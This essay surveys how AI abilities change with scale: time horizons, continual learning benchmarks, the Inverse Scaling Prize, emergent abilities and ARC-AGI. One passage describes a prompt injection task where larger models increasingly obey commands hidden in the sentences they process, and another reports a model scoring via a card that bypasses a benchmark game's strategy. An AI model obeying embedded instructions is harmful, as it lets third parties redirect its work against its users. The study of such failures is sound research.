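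As an example, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but the positions they chose were usually invalid. When the researchers pointed out the failures to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it kept repeating the same approach, even though the page already used a chess library that could have checked the positions. The researchers expect that newer models may get this task right, but they argue that a human programmer with much weaker coding skills would have checked the positions.

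They also reviewed the 37 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported when they released GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Few tested any of the functions on the list. The clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires discovering unfamiliar rules, and a test of customer service that requires cooperating with the user. This supports the claim that developers rarely measure these skills, but it doesn't show that the skills aren't improving. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles in the same series as ARC-AGI-2, Gemini moved from below the human average to above it in one generation.

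The paper's best evidence for something that hasn't changed comes from METR's time horizons. It concerns how quickly a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends on k, which describes how the risk of a fatal error changes during a task. If the risk is the same in every minute, k is 1 and the ratio is about 0.32. If k is smaller, the risk falls as the work goes on, as it would if the worker caught and repaired mistakes, and the ratio is lower. The ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 onward (k of about 0.68) and about 0.04 for people (k of about 0.36). From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the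 ratio stayed the same. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models make fewer errors per step but have not become better at recovering from them.

I doubt that the flat ratio shows this, because it may not measure a skill. Suppose a person and a model have the same 50% horizon. On tasks ten times as long as that horizon, the formula gives the person a 20% chance of success and the model 4%. On tasks a tenth as long, it gives the person 74% and the model 87%. A model that moved to the human ratio without lengthening its horizon would therefore become less reliable on short tasks. The human curve could also come from mixing people with different expertise. If some people lack the skills for even short tasks while others can complete long ones, the curve falls slowly even if nobody corrects any mistakes.

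As a remedy, Mineault and colleagues propose training models on data about how people think. This would include large behavioural studies from which researchers can infer the hidden steps, recordings of eye movements and of people thinking aloud, and brain recordings paired with behaviour. They suggest about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone. They would keep today's architectures and training methods, whereas Galatzer-Levy and colleagues attribute the weaknesses to architecture, but neither group expects compute alone to be enough. Training on brain activity has improved audio and video models in some experiments, but Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this kind of data would produce metacognition or flexibility.

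### Memory after deployment

Lifelong learning is the skill most often suggested as one that may stay flat. Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that memory had shown "very little improvement", relying on work by scientists who had tried to map the shape of AI ability, apparently Hendrycks and colleagues. They follow a theory of human cognition to divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten groups worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27 points in total and GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage. The tasks in that group include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week.

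The two zeros for memory are weak evidence that it has not improved at all, because they cover only two models and the scoring is coarse. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave both models zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, although Mollick reports that hallucinations have become rarer. Memory could also have improved without earning a point. Still, the zeros for memory have an obvious cause, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have fixed parameters.

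Developers work around the limit. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) notes that many models "fake persistence" with very long prompts or searches through stored records. This can be enough for recalling an address, but learning requires more. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many memory tests supply a finished history and then ask about it, which tests whether a model can use the history but not whether it has acquired a new ability. For example, a model that finds last week's note about balance sheets has only remembered something, whereas learning would mean that feedback on ten balance sheets led it to make fewer mistakes on the eleventh.

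Researchers have only recently begun to measure that kind of learning on a large scale. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five benchmarks for it, all from 2025 or 2026, and adds its own. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) adds another and tests eleven frontier model variants on it. It distinguishes agents that learn by updating their parameters from agents that keep their parameters fixed and adapt the software around the model.

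*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests one of the five with sequences of tasks that share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a code base or an opponent's strategy in a game. Only a system that retains its experience from earlier tasks can discover the structure. The benchmark scores the gain from experience separately from the model's initial ability. In mid-2026, the top system on the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, whose researchers helped to build the test, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its earlier tasks left in the prompt. Its average gain was 0.24. Dedicated memory systems did worse than this simple method, and agents often failed to reuse what they had seen. Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's larger series of models, had a smaller gain than Sonnet. So the gains were above zero, but greater general capability didn't reliably increase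 them.

### A board game that models began to learn

One measure of learning from experience looked flat in July 2026 but had changed by October. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark in which models play an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and has 21 possible objectives. A model plays ten times with fixed parameters, can write notes for itself, and receives the better score of its last two playthroughs. In the early experiments, scores stayed roughly flat however often a model played, and Epoch AI titled its launch analysis "AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice".

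To isolate learning, Epoch AI compares this result with the same model's better score when it gets only two playthroughs and has to do its best immediately. Both figures are the better of two attempts, so the extra playthroughs can't raise the score just by giving the model more chances of a lucky game. In July, the differences were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models gained between two and three. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better notes.

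The size of the change is uncertain. The gain of five objectives comes from one experimental setting, and the largest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. Epoch AI also revised the test in the meantime, for instance by making it clearer in the instructions, in late August, that the models must discover the objectives themselves. Giving models 18 playthroughs instead of ten made little difference, so practice seems to stop helping fairly soon. In July an outside auditor found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes, and that the set-up probably understated what the models could learn.

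A high score may also reflect a shortcut rather than general learning. GPT-6 Astra's average score was above the human median, partly because it had found a card that bypassed much of the game's strategy. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned it because it wanted to measure learning in general.

Even with these caveats, the result weakens the case that models' memory will never improve. The models still couldn't store anything in their parameters, but newer ones made better use of a notebook. The result doesn't show that compute caused this improvement, or that notes can replace every kind of learning. A few pages can hold the rules of thumb for a card game, but probably not the judgment someone develops by doing a job for years.

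Some researchers are trying to remove the limit. On October 27, 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a method in which a model alternates between use and a "sleep" phase. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model first holds new information in short-term components. During sleep, it transfers that information to newly activated parameters to avoid overwriting old knowledge, then trains on examples it generates by mixing what it knows. In one test, the model learned to translate into a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss on the earlier ones, while ordinary further training led to forgetting. The method is still research, and the mathematics experiments used a model with only 8 billion parameters.

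In December 2026, companies were still using models that didn't learn continuously from their work, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026). Mark Girolami, Devotion's chief scientist, attributes this mainly to how developers design and deploy AI systems, not necessarily to a fundamental limit of the architecture. His company sells a product based on that assumption, but the sleep experiments also suggest it is correct. If he is right, memory won't improve until developers change what happens after release, however much they enlarge their training runs.

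## Skills that get worse with scale

On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, as Saxena and colleagues found for 13 types of visual question. Whether such declines continue or reverse matters for the two views. Much of the evidence comes from a 2022 contest and later tests of the same tasks.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the first systematic search for tasks on which larger models do worse, a public contest with a $250,000 prize pool. Each entrant submitted at least 300 test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and a chart of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to exclude tasks that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. Reviewers judged how steadily scores fell, how many model families showed the decline, and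 how important and surprising the task was.

The organisers also paid workers to answer at least 50 questions from each task. On every winning task, the workers agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time. This check was necessary because anyone can make performance fall with scale by swapping the right and wrong answers to easy questions.

Eleven of the 99 submissions won third prizes. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes, mainly because nobody had shown convincingly that a failure would do harm in real use. They sorted the winners by four proposed causes, which they inferred from the tasks and did not test separately.

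| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | 4 | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | heavy | fonder |
| The model imitates a common human mistake | 1 | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | yes | no |
| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | Round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits | 94000 | 93786.33 |
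| Correct examples suggest a wrong rule | 2 | David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He played and won. Was that the right decision? | no | yes |

The prompt in the betting task began with ten solved examples in which every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost, so a model could infer that a bet is good if it wins. Small models answered almost at random. Larger models were capable enough to infer this rule, which led them to the wrong answer.

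Training models to follow instructions didn't reliably help. In one task, models had to copy a sentence without fixing its typo. Larger models fixed the typo more often, and accuracy fell more steeply with size in two model series trained this way.

The logic task about John's pet is weaker evidence of declining skill than its curve suggests. Small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0%, but the right answer to every question was "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. The drop in scores therefore probably reflects a change in the models' default answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability.

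### The same tasks on larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) at Google soon tested PaLM, a family of four models, on the contest's eleven winning tasks. The largest model used 2.5×10^24 FLOP, about five times as much as any model in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, they report that as the models got larger, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one.

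The paper's first version covered the four winners of the contest's first round. Ethan Perez, one of the organisers, objected that some of its prompts differed from the contest's. The prompts for some tasks had an added solved example, which gives the model a large hint, and the prompts for another left out some of the misleading examples that caused the decline. With the original prompts, performance turned upward on two of the four tasks rather than three. The final count of six out of eleven tasks uses the contest's own prompts and scoring.

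Despite the upturn, the largest PaLM model scored below the smallest on four of the six tasks. McKenzie and colleagues describe PaLM's curve as strongly U-shaped only for the rounding and betting tasks. Each curve also has just four points, so the upturn can depend on a single model's score.

Changing the prompt improved scores more than the extra compute did. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the scores that had still been falling with model size, on four tasks, became U-shaped or flat. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, scores on four tasks rose steadily with model size, and scores on the logic task were almost perfect at every size.

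Accuracy on the betting task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. GPT-4 also did well at identifying which piece of new information would help to answer a question, one of the four tasks on which PaLM had not reversed the decline. On the quotation task, however, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

By 2025, most of these tasks no longer produced falling curves. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the eleven tasks, with different amounts of reasoning. All three models scored above 98% on the logic task, and most were nearly perfect on the betting task. Claude Sonnet 4's exception was still the quotation task, where it did worse with extended reasoning than without it. The two OpenAI models improved on that task as they reasoned longer.

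These scores don't show that size alone fixed the problem. The newer models were trained differently and could reason before answering, which had already helped PaLM. The questions and answers have also been public for years, so they may have been in the training data. All three models date from 2025, so the results don't describe the best models of late 2026.

### How a score can fall and then rise

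Wei and colleagues suggest that a U-shaped curve appears when a task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor and get the wrong answer, and large models do the real task. For example, one contest question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A model that knows about beagles but overlooks the "not" will choose "dog".

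Let q be the chance that the model answers the plain question correctly, and n the chance that it heeds the "not". It gets the negated question right if it does both. With only two options, it also gets it right if it does neither, because the two mistakes cancel out. If q and n are independent,

accuracy = qn + (1 − q)(1 − n)

| Model | q (plain question) | n (heeding the "not") | Accuracy on the negated question |
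|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.90 | 86% |

Between the small and the medium model, knowledge improves a lot and nothing gets worse, yet the score drops by 32 points. Rearranging the formula shows why:

accuracy − ½ = 2(q − ½)(n − ½)

When n is below one half, the last factor is negative, so once knowledge (q) is above one half, any further gain in it lowers the score further below 50%. At n = 0.10, each extra point of q lowers accuracy by 0.8 points.

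The curve can turn upward well before the model heeds the "not" half the time. At q = 0.90 and n = 0.10, each extra point of n adds 0.8 points to the score and each extra point of q subtracts 0.8, so the score rises from there as soon as n improves faster than q. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how fast the two skills improve relative to each other, and the U appears because one began improving later than the other.

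The medium model scored 18%, far below the 50% or so expected by chance from a model that had lost the ability to answer. Reversing all its answers would give a score of 82%, which indicates that the model has a relevant skill and is misapplying it.

*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) expanded the contest's negation task to 1,718 questions and measured the two components separately in four model families. Accuracy on the plain questions rose roughly in a straight line with model size. The ability to tell a negated question from the original followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply. Before that rise, models gave the same answer to both versions, so as they got better at the plain questions, they got worse at the negated ones.

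The position of the steep rise determined the shape of the overall curve. If the rise came beyond the largest model in a family, the score only fell. If it came in the middle, the curve was U-shaped, and if it came before the smallest model, the score only rose. Better prompts moved the rise to smaller models. With a plain prompt, three of the four families got worse with size, but with solved examples that showed step-by-step reasoning, all four improved with size. GPT-3's curve took all three shapes as the prompts got better.

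The same models, tested on the same questions, can produce a falling, U-shaped or rising curve. But the size of the dips may not be typical, because Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 test questions from those where accuracy on the plain version clearly rose with model size. That choice makes the effect of ignoring the "not" easier to see.

### When longer reasoning lowers the score

Extra inference compute usually improves performance, but it can also make it worse. Gema and colleagues looked for such cases in nine reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, three Claude models and three OpenAI models. In some tests, they varied the length of reasoning by assigning the model a budget, with instructions such as "think harder". In others, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by reasoning length.

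In their simplest task, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probability statements or computer code. The answer is always two. With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little or no reasoning to 85–90% with long reasoning. With the code, it fell to about 80%. The model often reached the simple answer in its reasoning and then went back to the distracting material, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

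OpenAI's o3 was mostly unaffected by these distractions but had trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. One prompt gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. Adding irrelevant puzzles improved o3's score, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were by far the most useful clue, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Showing it the habits and grades of 8 or 16 other students largely removed the problem.

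The steepest decline, DeepSeek R1's drop from 70% to 30% accuracy on the counting task with five distractions, is also the hardest to interpret. It appeared only when the researchers let the model choose how long to reason and then sorted its answers by length. That comparison can't show that long reasoning causes mistakes, because a model that has already made a mistake may reason for longer. Longer answers to logic puzzles were also less accurate when models chose the length, but several models improved when the researchers assigned larger reasoning budgets.

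Assigning reasoning budgets is a better test of cause and effect, and Claude still declines on the counting task when budgets are assigned. But the instruction to think harder may itself suggest that a question is difficult. When the prompt said that the model didn't have to use the whole budget, Claude Opus 4 declined less on the version with code. Longer reasoning seems to hurt some models on some tasks, but by less than the most dramatic figures suggest.

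The declines also occurred only on particular kinds of question. Gema and colleagues found no decline on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, even though one of them contains irrelevant information. Distracting remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy on the counting task by at most about two points. On most of the contest's tasks, where larger models had done worse, accuracy stayed flat or improved with longer reasoning.

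Other work limits how far this result generalises. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes imposing a reasoning length on a model, for example by adding the word "Wait" whenever it is about to stop, from training it to reason longer with reinforcement learning. Wu found that the apparent benefit of imposing longer lengths came largely from cutting answers short at the low end of the range, which lowered the scores there. Models trained to reason longer, however, exceeded their earlier best scores. A bad result at an imposed length is therefore weak evidence about what a model could achieve after training at that length.

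A higher token limit doesn't guarantee longer reasoning. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 6,000 tokens per answer with a limit of 16,000, but only about 5,000 with limits of 32,000 and 64,000. A chart of scores against token limits could therefore make it seem that more reasoning lowered the scores, when the model had reasoned less. Gema's team avoided this problem by plotting scores against the number of tokens the models actually used.

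*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a model can use inference compute to extend one line of reasoning, to produce several complete answers and choose among them, or to search through partial solutions. The counting experiment tested only the first of these.

Taking a majority vote among several answers can also lower a score, for a different reason. Voting makes the model more likely to settle on its usual answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independent. If the model is right in 85% of attempts, a majority vote of five raises its chance of being right to about 97%. If it is right in only 30%, the vote lowers that chance to about 16%. Voting therefore widens the gap between questions the model usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong.

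### When a decline is likely to last

Sometimes a falling curve comes from two skills that are both improving. McKenzie and colleagues had let entrants measure the difference in log-odds between two prompts, but later noticed that if a model improves quickly on one prompt and slowly on the other, the difference grows with scale and can look like a worsening fault. Experiments with Codex, a model trained on computer code, found a real gap of this kind. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, larger versions still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, but they fell further behind their own performance on clean prompts. Their skill with buggy prompts improved more slowly than their skill with clean ones, which fits the weak lasting view.

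A real decline is probably temporary if it happens because one component skill improves faster than another, and the slower one is still improving. The negation, rounding and betting tasks fit this pattern. Researchers can check for it by testing the components separately, as Zhang's team did, or by adding a solved example to see whether the model can do the task once the task is clear. The contest also favoured temporary declines, because it selected tasks whose curves fell over the range of model sizes then available, and some of those curves were bound to turn upward at slightly larger sizes.

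A decline is more likely to continue if training rewards the wrong answer. In ordinary text, "fonder" nearly always follows "Absence makes the heart grow", so a model that predicts text better will usually be more confident of it. Further training on text could also teach the model when an instruction should override a familiar phrase, and McKenzie and colleagues found it hard to predict which effect would be stronger. GPT-4's poor result suggests that scale had not solved the problem by 2023, but o3 and o4-mini later improved with longer reasoning, which suggests that a change of method can solve it.

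Performance on the prompt injection task is the most likely to keep declining if developers only add compute. The task is to copy or capitalise sentences without obeying commands hidden in them. Models improved up to about 10^21 FLOP as they learned to copy, then got worse as they learned to follow instructions well enough to obey the hidden ones. A forecast based on the small models would have wrongly predicted further improvement. McKenzie and colleagues expected the weakness to persist because training didn't teach models to separate instructions from the material they were processing. They thought developers could reduce it by marking the two differently in training.

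Most of the contest's results therefore favour the transient view over the strong lasting view, although many of the recoveries needed better prompts or new training as well as compute. The evidence on longer reasoning also fits the transient view, but it covers only one step between model generations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy on the counting task with one irrelevant mathematical statement in the prompt, while the Claude 4 models did so only with several.

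## Skills that jump, and whether a jump can be foreseen

On the prompt injection task, a forecast based on small models would have missed the later decline. When small models stay at chance on a skill, a forecast could miss a later rise. Whether forecasters can avoid that mistake depends on whether jumps are real and whether the flat part of a curve contains any sign of them.

### Emergent abilities

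*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance up to some amount of compute and then climb well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the climb. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until compute reached 2×10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. On MMLU, models at or below about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models with 3×10^23 to 5×10^23 FLOP did much better.

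One of their examples, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a flat curve can mislead. On this test, called Word in Context, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored at chance even at their largest sizes, about 5×10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, and its largest version rose above chance at 2.5×10^24 FLOP. More compute overcame what had looked like a limit of the architecture, which is a reason for caution about the similar diagnosis of Gemini's trouble with missing parts of pictures.

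Factors other than compute also mattered. On 14 tasks, a mid-sized PaLM model scored above chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggest this was because PaLM had better training data, with more code and more languages, and a better way of splitting numbers into digits.

Some of the jumps may also look steeper than they were because there were so few models. DeepMind's Gopher series went straight from 7 billion parameters to 280 billion, a 43-fold increase in compute. Between the two largest Chinchilla models, compute increased 66-fold. Across gaps that large, a steady rise in score would look the same on a chart as a sudden one.

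### How an all-or-nothing score hides progress

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the researcher's choice of metric produces the jump. If a metric gives no credit for a nearly right answer, a skill can improve steadily for a long time before the score moves. When they rescored the same model outputs with metrics that change gradually, they found mostly smooth curves.

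For example, if an answer requires ten correct steps, and each step is correct independently with probability p, the whole answer is correct with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per step | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70% has improved a great deal, but its score on a 100-question test would barely change. From 80% onward, the score rises sharply. Scoring each step separately would show no jump.

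*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* by Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) connects this to scaling laws. In 24 models from four families, the researchers measured how often the right next token was the model's first choice. The negative logarithm of that share fell as a power law in model size. The chance of getting N tokens in a row right is then

P = exp(−C · N · S^(−α))

where S is the number of parameters and C is a constant. Yue and colleagues conclude that emergence follows from a smooth law, and that a larger N makes the transition sharper.

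The second conclusion doesn't follow from their formula if model size is on the usual logarithmic axis. Increasing N moves the curve toward larger models without changing its shape, so its steepest slope is always about 0.85α per tenfold increase in size. Yue and colleagues found an α just under 0.1 for the first-choice token, so the score could never gain more than about 8.5 points per tenfold increase. A model would have to be roughly 1,800 times larger to raise the per-step score from 80% to 90%. For the ten-step score to go from 11% to 90% within a single tenfold increase, α would have to be about 1.35.

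Compounding therefore explains the long flat stretch better than the steep rise after it. For a score to jump from one model to the next, the individual steps must improve much faster than text prediction in general does. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they probably cluster, because a model that misunderstands a problem gets most of its steps wrong and may otherwise get them all right.

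### What is left after changing the score

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and all three still showed the jump. They also looked at the loss on six tasks where LaMDA models' scores had jumped. Below 10^22 FLOP, where scores were near the floor, the loss was already improving, as expected from Schaeffer's argument. On the tasks where models had to write out an answer, the loss also began falling faster at the point where the score jumped.

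But an improving loss doesn't always mean a model is getting closer to the right answer. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss improved for the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models made less extreme guesses. The losses for the right and wrong options separated only at a certain scale. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and puts 70% of its probability on a random option and 10% on each of the others. Its average loss is 1.82. If it learns to give every option 25%, its loss falls to 1.39, although it still knows nothing about the question. So the loss can show progress below the floor, as an earlier section described, but some of that progress may be a reduction in overconfidence.

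In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) took account of this problem by plotting scores against the model's overall training loss instead of compute. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them throughout training on six English and six Chinese datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

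On eight of the datasets, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. For the two exams, the researchers repeated the analysis with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it was no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving four options equal probability, so the models showed real knowledge of the answers only below a loss of 2.2.

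This is good evidence that some flat stretches aren't caused by the scoring method, but Du and colleagues used the gradual metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams. Given the prompt-format results for MMLU, the models may have been learning to connect answers with letters as well as learning the subjects. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so it can't be applied to another developer's models. Scores rose gradually past the threshold, so what remains after changing the metric looks more like a change in slope than a sudden jump.

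In principle, a skill can have a threshold that no change of metric would remove. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task that a Transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. It is less clear how often such thresholds matter outside artificial tasks, because a model that writes out intermediate steps can probably succeed with fewer layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for abrupt changes inside models rather than in their scores, and reports finding some.

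Chance in training can also affect whether a model acquires a skill. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as starting from different random weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same model from different random seeds. On some tasks the results formed two clusters, one for runs that acquired the skill and one for runs that didn't, with few in between.

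Suppose a training run scores 90% if the model acquires a skill and 10% if it doesn't, and the share of runs that acquire it rises from 10% to 50% to 90% across three model sizes. The average score then rises steadily, from 18% to 50% to 82%. But a developer who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 10% or 90%, with a jump from one to the other, or even a jump and then a fall. The jump is real, but its position depends partly on luck, and a second series of models might show it at a different size. Since almost nobody trains a frontier model twice, such luck could account for some of the surprising jumps.

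Part of the dispute is over what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability is still emergent if it appears suddenly on one metric but gradually on a finer one. Havlík defines emergence as a whole network's ability to do things its single neurons can't, so he thinks the debates over metrics and thresholds miss the point. A skill that improves smoothly may also be emergent in this sense, so his definition doesn't help forecast how a skill will improve. By October 2026, the textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented the suddenness of emergence as disputed.

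### Skills learned one at a time

Single skills can improve in jumps while the average across skills improves smoothly, as Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network learns in discrete pieces, called quanta. A model either has a piece or lacks it, and it acquires the pieces in order of how much they reduce its loss, so the ones it needs most often come first.

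Suppose the share of predictions that need the k-th piece is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), so that a few pieces are needed constantly and many are needed rarely. Once a model has learned the first n pieces, its remaining loss comes from the pieces it hasn't learned, and their shares add up to a total proportional to n^(−α). If every piece takes up the same space in the network, n is proportional to the number of parameters, and the average loss falls as a power law in model size. Each skill still goes from absent to present in one step, but each step lowers the average loss only slightly.

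The researchers built an artificial problem with many small subtasks, some common and some rare. The network learned each subtask abruptly, starting with the common ones, and the average loss followed a power law. In real language models, they found that prediction improved quite suddenly with model size for some tokens and gradually for others, presumably because predicting the latter draws on many skills at once. The evidence from real models is weaker because nobody can list the skills they learn and check the order.

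If the model is roughly right, a lagging skill may be far down the list. With α = 0.1, a skill needed to predict text a tenth as often as another is about eight times further down, so a model needs about eight times as many parameters to reach it. If the developer increases the training text in proportion to the parameters, that takes about 66 times as much compute, or between three and four years at Aschenbrenner's growth rate. The rare skill shows no progress until it appears. This fits the transient view, with the kind of delays Toner expects. But the order depends on what reduces the loss on the training text, which isn't the same as what people find useful. A skill that hardly ever helps to predict text could be so far down the list that no realistic model would reach it without other training.

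Whether a score jumps also depends on how broad the test is. MMLU draws on thousands of pieces of knowledge, so the model predicts that its score will rise fairly smoothly once a system can handle the question format. A jump is more likely on a test of one narrow skill. It is also more likely when each question requires several pieces of knowledge together, because the score can't rise until the system has learned the rarest one.

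### ARC-AGI

The best-known recent jumps are on the ARC-AGI puzzles. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed the first version, then called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, among the tasks on which no model did better than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% on it in tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. When ARC-AGI-3, which requires models to work out unfamiliar interactive environments, came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September.

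The odds of success rose about 400-fold on ARC-AGI-2 in 14 months and about 330-fold on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six.

The scoring method may explain some of the first rise. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle counts as solved only if every square in the answer grid is right. If squares were independent, a model that got 97% of them right would solve about 5% of puzzles with 100 squares, and one that got 99.9% right would solve about 90%. But squares are far from independent, because a model that finds the rule can fill in the whole grid. The true effect is therefore probably much smaller.

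Training compute alone is unlikely to explain the jump. At half an order of magnitude a year, compute grows about 1.8-fold in six months, and that increase would have to produce a steeper rise than any seen in the controlled experiments. Developers don't publish the actual figures, however, and a particular model may have used much more compute than its predecessor. The models' data and training methods also changed between March and September, and no public result separates their effects from that of the extra compute.

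The score depended on the harness, the software around the model. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it treats as the like-for-like comparison. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. In odds, that is about a 600-fold difference, larger than the whole gain from March to September, although odds are imprecise so close to 100%. A chart that put the 0.5% next to the 99.9% would greatly overstate how much the models had improved.

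Targeted effort is harder to judge. OpenAI included ARC-AGI results in its launch of Astra, which shows that developers care about these scores. The foundation keeps the test puzzles private, which makes them hard to memorise, but a developer can still train on similar ones. The foundation also designs each version of the test around what current models can't do, so a score near zero at launch is partly a result of selection, like the falling curves in the Inverse Scaling Prize.

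ARC-AGI shows that AI scores on a test people find easy can rise from near zero within months. The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 also show that near-perfect scores on the first version had not carried over to a new kind of puzzle. In March 2026, the curve showed no sign of a coming rise, so a forecaster who expected one would have had to rely on the history of the earlier versions.

### How common each kind of curve is

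ARC-AGI is one famous case, but a forecaster needs to know how skills behave in general. Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests from many researchers, by how scores changed with scale. Counting the tasks on their lists gives these totals.

| Curve | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improves smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 | 32% |
| No model better than chance | 45 | 21% |
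| Gets worse | 5 | 2% |
| Above chance, but unrelated to scale | 27 | 13% |
| Too few examples, incomplete or unclear | 8 | 4% |

Jumps were slightly more common than smooth improvement. The labels depend on a judgment about what counts as near chance, though two of the researchers had to agree on every task they called emergent. The kind of skill a task tested poorly predicted whether performance would jump. Tasks about analogies and social reasoning jumped relatively often, but logical reasoning did not stand out, and arithmetic jumped less often than the researchers had expected.

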